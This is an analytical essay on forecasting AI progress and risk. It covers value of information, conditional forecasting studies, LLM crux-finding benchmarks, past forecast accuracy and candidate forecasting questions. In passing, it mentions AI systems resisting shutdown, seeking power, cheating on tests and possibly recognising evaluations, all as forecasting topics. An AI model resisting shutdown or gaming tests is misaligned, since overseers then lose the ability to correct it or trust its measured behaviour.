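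Each side bases its default view on a precedent. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants pointed out that many large animals went extinct after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. Evidence can shift these starting points. One concerned participant lowered their forecast from 22.9% to 17.5% after learning that the record of *Homo sapiens* wiping out other human species was less bleak than expected. But a forecast about AI in 2030 provides little evidence about which precedent is the better guide to 2100, which would explain why the near-term questions did so little to bring the two sides closer.

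Sceptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments, on the grounds that arguments with many steps usually fail to predict the future. It is unclear whether this distrust is a general habit of mind. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one reader suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to give a longer argument, whatever kind of argument they prefer. Another replied that this doesn't make such arguments more reliable. Researchers could investigate whether the habit is general by testing whether the same people place different weight on theory in debates unrelated to AI. The institute has proposed a study of this kind.

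Social influence is harder to separate from good judgement. For each group, the most valuable question that would resolve by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants expected that whatever persuaded people they trusted would probably persuade them too, and weren't planning to follow the crowd. This is reasonable, but it helps disagreement persist because each group discounts the experts most likely to bring it unwelcome news. There was also some plain deference, as when one sceptic doubled a forecast because most other people's were higher.

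The questions were part of the problem. Both sides thought instrumental convergence was important, but a question about whether four published papers would demonstrate it had no value to the median person in either group. Some participants thought such a demonstration would be easy to produce, and one objected that everything depended on who judged it. Vague wording also lets people imagine different events. A worried person who is told that an AI will resist being shut down may picture it defying a government, while a sceptic may picture a harmless technicality. They would then seem to disagree about what the event means, even though they might react the same way to any particular case.

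Better questions could therefore close more of the gap than these did. They probably couldn't close most of it by 2030, because the groups' largest differences were about what happens after AI becomes very capable. Different starting assumptions fit that pattern better than ignorance or misunderstanding, though the study wasn't designed to separate the effect of those assumptions from that of social influence.

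### Is a worldview a driver?

A worldview can be upstream of a person's opinions on several cruxes. If a sceptic came to trust long arguments, their views on takeoff, alignment and catastrophe might all change together, but the technical facts those views are about would stay the same.

Differences in the kind of evidence people trust can make cruxes look connected when they aren't. If people who trust theory tend to expect both a fast takeoff and hard alignment, and people who trust precedent tend to expect neither, the two answers will be correlated in a survey even if no respondent thinks one affects the other. Conditional forecasts are more reliable evidence because they compare what the same person believes under different assumptions.

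Using worldview to explain people's opinions about AI is circular if those opinions are the only evidence of their worldview. Field's "tool" and "agent" clusters have this weakness because he identified them from the opinions they are supposed to explain. A fairer test would measure worldview using other subjects, such as how far a person trusts theory over precedent in economics or medicine.

Worldviews also affect AI development when the people who hold them make the decisions. A superforecaster who distrusts long arguments has no effect on a laboratory, but an investor with the same distrust could stop a data centre, and a president could stop a treaty. Koçak and colleagues analysed the reasoning of podcast guests including Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI. His assumptions about AI influence what his company builds, so a forecaster has reason to treat them as part of what shapes AI's future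 as well as opinions about it.

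## Which variables deserve forecasting effort?

A question about AI's future deserves forecasting effort if its answer is uncertain, affects several other questions, will become measurable soon, and could change what someone such as an investor or legislator does. Few questions meet all four criteria. The location of the world's leading chip factories in 2028 affects who will hold computing power, but there is little doubt that most will still be in Taiwan. Whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 is uncertain and important, but the answer will come far too late to inform decisions made in 2027.

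### Learning a lot and changing nothing

Suppose takeoff has a 50% chance of being fast. Some question is equally likely to have the answer yes, which would raise that chance to 90%, or no, which would lower it to 10%. A funder is deciding whether to pay for tests of dangerous AI capabilities, which would be useful at either speed. A legislator is choosing between emergency powers, which would be wasteful in a slow takeoff, and an ordinary law, which would come too late in a fast one. The table gives invented scores for each choice.

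| Choice | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff | Average now | After a yes | After a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funder pays for tests | 10 | 4 | 7 | 9.4 | 4.6 |
| Funder keeps the money | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Legislator backs emergency powers | 10 | −4 | 3 | 8.6 | −2.6 |
| Legislator backs an ordinary law | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0.4 | 3.6 |

The funder should pay for the tests whatever the answer is. Her average score is 7 without the answer and (9.4 + 4.6)/2 = 7 with it, so the answer is worth nothing to her, even though it changes her beliefs a lot. The legislator would back emergency powers without the answer but switch to the ordinary law if the answer is no. The answer raises his average score from 3 to (8.6 + 3.6)/2 = 6.1, so it is worth 3.1 points to him. It would be worth nothing if it came after the vote.

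The legislator also doesn't need a precise forecast. Emergency powers have the higher average score whenever the chance of a fast takeoff is above 44%, so two advisers who put that chance at 60% and 95% should recommend the same vote.

### When to watch the barometer

A downstream variable can be a better target for forecasting than its causes if it is easier to observe, or if a decision depends on the combined effect of many causes. Suppose the pace of AI progress is the product of four inputs, and forecasters typically misjudge each by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the product is a factor of 2^√4, or 4. A direct measurement of the pace that is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5 would be much more accurate. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed was a measurement of this kind, and it was useful even though research returns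 remained unknown.

The causes matter more to someone who wants to change the outcome, or to predict it after conditions have changed. Downstream measures can also stop being useful when developers optimize for them. Sarma and colleagues cite MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, close to human experts. Later models all scored near the top, so the exam could barely distinguish them. GPT-4 could also guess missing answer options 57% of the time, which suggests it may have seen the questions during training.

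### How much does a question tell someone?

Mutual information is the amount by which the answer to one question should reduce uncertainty about another, on average. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, use this formula:

I = H(p) − q × H(p₁) − (1 − q) × H(p₀)

H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)

Here p is the present chance of the outcome, q is the chance of a yes, and p₁ and p₀ are the chances of the outcome after a yes and after a no. H measures uncertainty in bits, from 0 for a certainty to 1 for a fair coin. Apart from the units, I is the value of information that the Forecasting Research Institute used in its adversarial collaboration.

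For example, suppose a catastrophe has a 10% chance. A dramatic event with a 2% chance of happening would raise that to 60%, and its absence would lower it to about 9%. Learning whether the event happens provides an average of 0.022 bits of information about the catastrophe. A duller question, with equal chances of moving the estimate to 17% or 3%, provides 0.043 bits, nearly twice as much. The dramatic question is less informative because the event probably won't happen.

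Mutual information is symmetric, so it can't show which variable causes which. For example, the mutual information between a barometer reading and a storm is the same in either direction.

Working out the conditional probabilities can also improve the original forecast. *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* describes someone who raises their forecast of an outcome from 10% to 13% after thinking about a related event. For example, they might give the related event a 25% chance, and the outcome a 34% chance if that event happens and a 6% chance if it doesn't. The overall probability is then 0.25 × 0.34 + 0.75 × 0.06 = 0.13.

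### Seventy-five questions from 24 interviews

Forecasters have mostly studied how to answer questions well, not how to choose them, which has received much less study. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each to find informative questions. Each person estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, then named events before then that would change the estimate. The researchers turned these events into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the answers.

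Eight sceptical superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and their answers helped the researchers choose a shorter list. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each question on that list. Eleven experts, who were more worried, each answered a random selection. Superforecasters also rated popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold Markets. The table gives the average value of some of the questions, as a percentage of what someone would learn by finding out whether AI causes extinction.

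| Event | Origin | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people by 2050 and the world's response doesn't help | Interviews | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI cuts many people off from money, voting, travel or the internet by 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI that seeks power by 2050 | Interviews | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| No aligned human-level AI exists by 2070 | Interviews | 0.37% | 14.71% |
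| AI passes a well-known version of the Turing test by 2030 | Platform | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| AI matches human intelligence by 2040 | Platform | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| AI buys over $1 million of goods or services a year by itself by 2030 | Interviews | 0.02% | 0.98% |

Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to superforecasters as those from the platforms. This gap is unsurprising, because the platform questions were chosen for their popularity. The ranking of individual questions is also uncertain. One superforecaster gave the second event in the table a 0.5% chance but would have raised their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Without that person, the question's average would fall from 3.55% to about 0.5%.

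For the experts, questions with deadlines between 2040 and 2070 were worth 5.9% on average, compared with 0.63% for those due by 2030. The most informative answers would therefore take decades to arrive. Forecasters may have to settle for near-term questions that are only modestly informative but resolve in time to be useful.

Seven of the study's superforecasters also estimated the risk under all sixteen combinations of four events, which the adversarial collaboration did not test. The events were the first three in the table and experts concluding that pathogens capable of causing extinction will soon be cheap and practical to make. The seven forecasters' average estimate started at 0.94%. It would rise to roughly 10% if all four events happened and fall to about 0.3% if none did. So even when no single question would do much to settle the debate, several answers that shift the risk in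 the same direction could change sceptics' estimates substantially.

### Can AI find the right questions?

Answering forecasting questions has become much cheaper. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by July 2026 AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability. If anyone can get a good forecast quickly, choosing the right question becomes a larger part of the work.

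Dai and Piao's team tested whether language models can do that part too. They gave eight models recent news and 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For each question, a model had to propose a crux that would resolve within a particular 30-day window. Another model then worked out when the crux had resolved, and the researchers compared the market price over the 24 hours before and after. They couldn't know what the price would have been if the crux had resolved the other way, but if market prices are well calibrated, the average information in the price changes is a fair estimate of the cruxes' mutual information with the market questions.

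Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 0.016 bits per crux, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.014 and GPT-5.4 at 0.013. More capable models generally did better. Picking a moment at random scored 0.007 bits, and picking the largest price movement with hindsight scored 0.129. Knowing how Claude's cruxes had turned out also helped other models forecast the final outcomes, reducing their average squared error from 0.198 to 0.176.

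Small differences in a crux's wording had large effects on its value. One market was on whether the loot from the Louvre theft would be returned by the end of the year. Claude's crux was whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and the price change around the arrests gave it a value of 0.135 bits. Another model's crux was whether police would arrest and charge a suspect. The charges came four days after the arrests, when the market price already reflected the news, so that crux had a value of only 0.002 bits.

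These results are weak evidence about questions about 2050, because the test covers events that settle within months and have an active market. Prices can also move for unrelated reasons.

Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, tested whether models can identify what their own forecasts depend on. They had models forecast 59 college basketball games and 15 Metaculus events many times. They defined a crux as a question on which those forecasts disagreed and whose answer could have changed the conclusion. They also asked a model to predict the cruxes without seeing the forecasts.

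The researchers mixed the predicted cruxes with the actual ones and grouped those that meant roughly the same thing. For basketball, only 13.4% of the groups contained both kinds, whereas about 39% would have if the two lists had been random samples of the same cruxes. On Metaculus the figures were 39.9% and 70.9%. In one example, a model predicted that an airline's cash would be a crux for whether it would go bankrupt. But cash wouldn't be a crux if every forecast made the same assumption about it and they differed only about a rival's recent bankruptcy. Extracting cruxes from a single finished forecast worked better than predicting them but still missed many.

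The models were mostly small, and the test counted trivial and important cruxes equally. Still, the conditional-trees interviews relied on experts to say in advance what would change their minds, and nobody has checked whether people are better at this than models. One could ask several experts to write out full forecasts, find where they differ, and then write the questions.

### What past forecasts got wrong

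The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores predictions that 169 experts and superforecasters made in 2022. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table shows the average probability each group gave to things AI later did.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
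| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four surprises count less against the forecasters than four independent ones would, because faster progress in language models could explain them all. The forecasters also expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events.

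Later forecasts of AI had similar problems. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it the most. Leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and the advances they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen. *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo first estimated that actual progress was 65% as fast as in the scenario, and later raised that estimate to about 75%.

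Forecasts about politics may be less accurate than forecasts about technology. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) argues that Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, was mostly right about technology and mostly wrong about politics, geopolitics and culture. Extrapolating past trends is a good way to predict training compute, but it doesn't work for elections.

Forecasters' short-term accuracy doesn't show whom to trust about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Long-range dates deserve even less trust, because nobody can measure how accurate predictions of human-level AI are until it arrives. Sarma and colleagues cite a review of 95 older predictions of AI timelines, in which experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts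 and from predictions that had already failed. They consider trends in computing power and investment much more robust signals than any particular date.

### Planning with a rough forecast

An official who hears that some AI disaster has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether any available policy would change that chance. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend conditional questions, such as how a timeline would change under different investment or diplomatic choices. To estimate the effect of a restriction on training runs itself, a forecaster should assume that the restriction happens for a reason unrelated to AI progress, such as a court ruling.

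Sarma and colleagues also argue that much planning doesn't need a precise forecast. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. Governments could likewise build up technical expertise and the capacity to test AI systems, which would be useful whether human-level AI arrived in 2030 or 2050. The funder in the invented example faced such a choice. Forecasts are more valuable for policies that make sense only on some timelines, such as strict near-term safety requirements.

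For these, the review suggests watching for signs that a plan needs revision, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks or automating more than half of AI research. But it warns against treating such signs as automatic triggers, because policy changed little when AI passed earlier milestones that had once seemed remarkable.

The main objection is that every preparation costs money, and a sufficiently terrible scenario can seem to justify almost any amount of spending. Planners therefore need a rough idea of which scenarios are likely enough to prepare for, just as the legislator needed to know whether the chance of a fast takeoff was above 44%. They also need to consider timing, because if human-level AI arrives within a few years, many of the preparations that Sarma and colleagues describe won't be ready.

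### Seven candidates

The table gives a possible forecasting question for each of seven variables, and a decision that the answer could inform.

| Variable | Question | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI research done by AI | What share of research tasks that take a person two to four hours will OpenAI's agents complete without help in June 2027? | Whether to require safety reviews before companies use new models internally |
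| Research returns | If a company doubles its AI research labour but not its chips, how much faster will its algorithms improve? | Whether a limit on chips would slow takeoff |
| Compute growth | How many H100-equivalents will be operating worldwide at the end of 2029? | How much electricity capacity to start building |
| Carry-over of alignment results | If a method halves cheating in one model, will it cut cheating by at least a quarter in its successor? | Whether a developer can rely on earlier safety evidence |
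| Speed of adoption | What share of US hospitals and software firms will use AI agents every week in December 2027? | When to expand retraining and unemployment insurance |
| Conditional policy response | If AI causes over $1 billion of damage in 2027, will Congress require safety tests within a year? | Whether to draft a bill in advance |
| Arrival date of AGI | When will most of the LEAP panel agree that AGI exists? | Whether to start a project that takes decades |

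The share of AI research done by AI best meets the criteria. It bears on takeoff speed, and it can change quickly, as it did when OpenAI's figure doubled between March and October 2026. The main weakness is that companies choose the tasks and decide whether to publish the results. An outside evaluator with a fixed set of tasks could reduce both problems, although even a good measure of completed tasks wouldn't show how much faster research had become.

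Research returns are further upstream and harder to measure. A company could randomly give some research teams more AI labour and compare their results within months. That would show how far labour can replace chips, but finding out whether progress speeds up further progress would take longer. In the earlier example of gentle acceleration, each doubling of software took 7% less time than the last. If measurements of doubling time are typically off by 20%, a single change of that size would be too small to detect. The fifth doubling would take about a quarter less time than the first, but if the first took six months, all five would take over two years. A clear slowdown would be easier to detect.

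Compute growth is easy to measure, but for the next two years it is less uncertain than the other candidates because many of the data centres are already under construction. Forecasting effort is better spent on compute in 2029 or 2030. In late 2025, the median expert on FRI's panel expected the world's largest data centres to have 92 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2030, up from 36 in 2024, which is growth of only about 17% a year. This figure is a poor substitute for a direct forecast of AI compute because it includes data centres that do other work and doesn't count improvements in chips.

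Forecasters give too little attention to how well alignment results carry over to new models. Fifteen of the 21 experts McCaslin and colleagues interviewed named warning signs directly related to alignment, but alignment made up only 12% of the categories they assigned to platform questions. The proposed question can be answered as soon as a developer trains the next model, and the answer would affect both release decisions and estimates of alignment difficulty. However, cheating is hard to measure in a model that may recognise the test.

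Differences in adoption between industries are more informative than the national average, because they help show whether greater capability is enough to overcome obstacles such as liability. Governments can wait for evidence of lost jobs before they pay for retraining, but Sarma and colleagues point out that creating the programmes takes years. Even an imprecise early warning would therefore be valuable.

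Forecasts of how governments would respond to events could help campaigners and companies decide what to prepare for. Past forecasts give little reason to expect great accuracy, and Alexander lists conditional forecasting as an open challenge for AI. If each condition has a 10% chance of being met, a forecaster also has to answer a hundred questions to get about ten that can be scored. It would help to ask how likely a law is if the event doesn't occur as well, because the event is a useful warning sign only if it changes the chance of a law.

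A single arrival date for AGI deserves the least forecasting effort. Although it combines nearly every other variable on the list, nobody can check a forecast of it until it is too late to use. Moving the 2050 median from FRI's expert panel by five years would change few decisions due in 2027. Sarma and colleagues call the difference between 2027 and 2030 "a distinction of limited operational consequence". AI may also become excellent at some jobs while remaining poor at others, so a system that outperforms people in 80% of fields could be close to AGI or decades away. A pension planner may still want a rough range of dates, but a regulator would learn more from a forecast of which jobs AI will be able to do next year.
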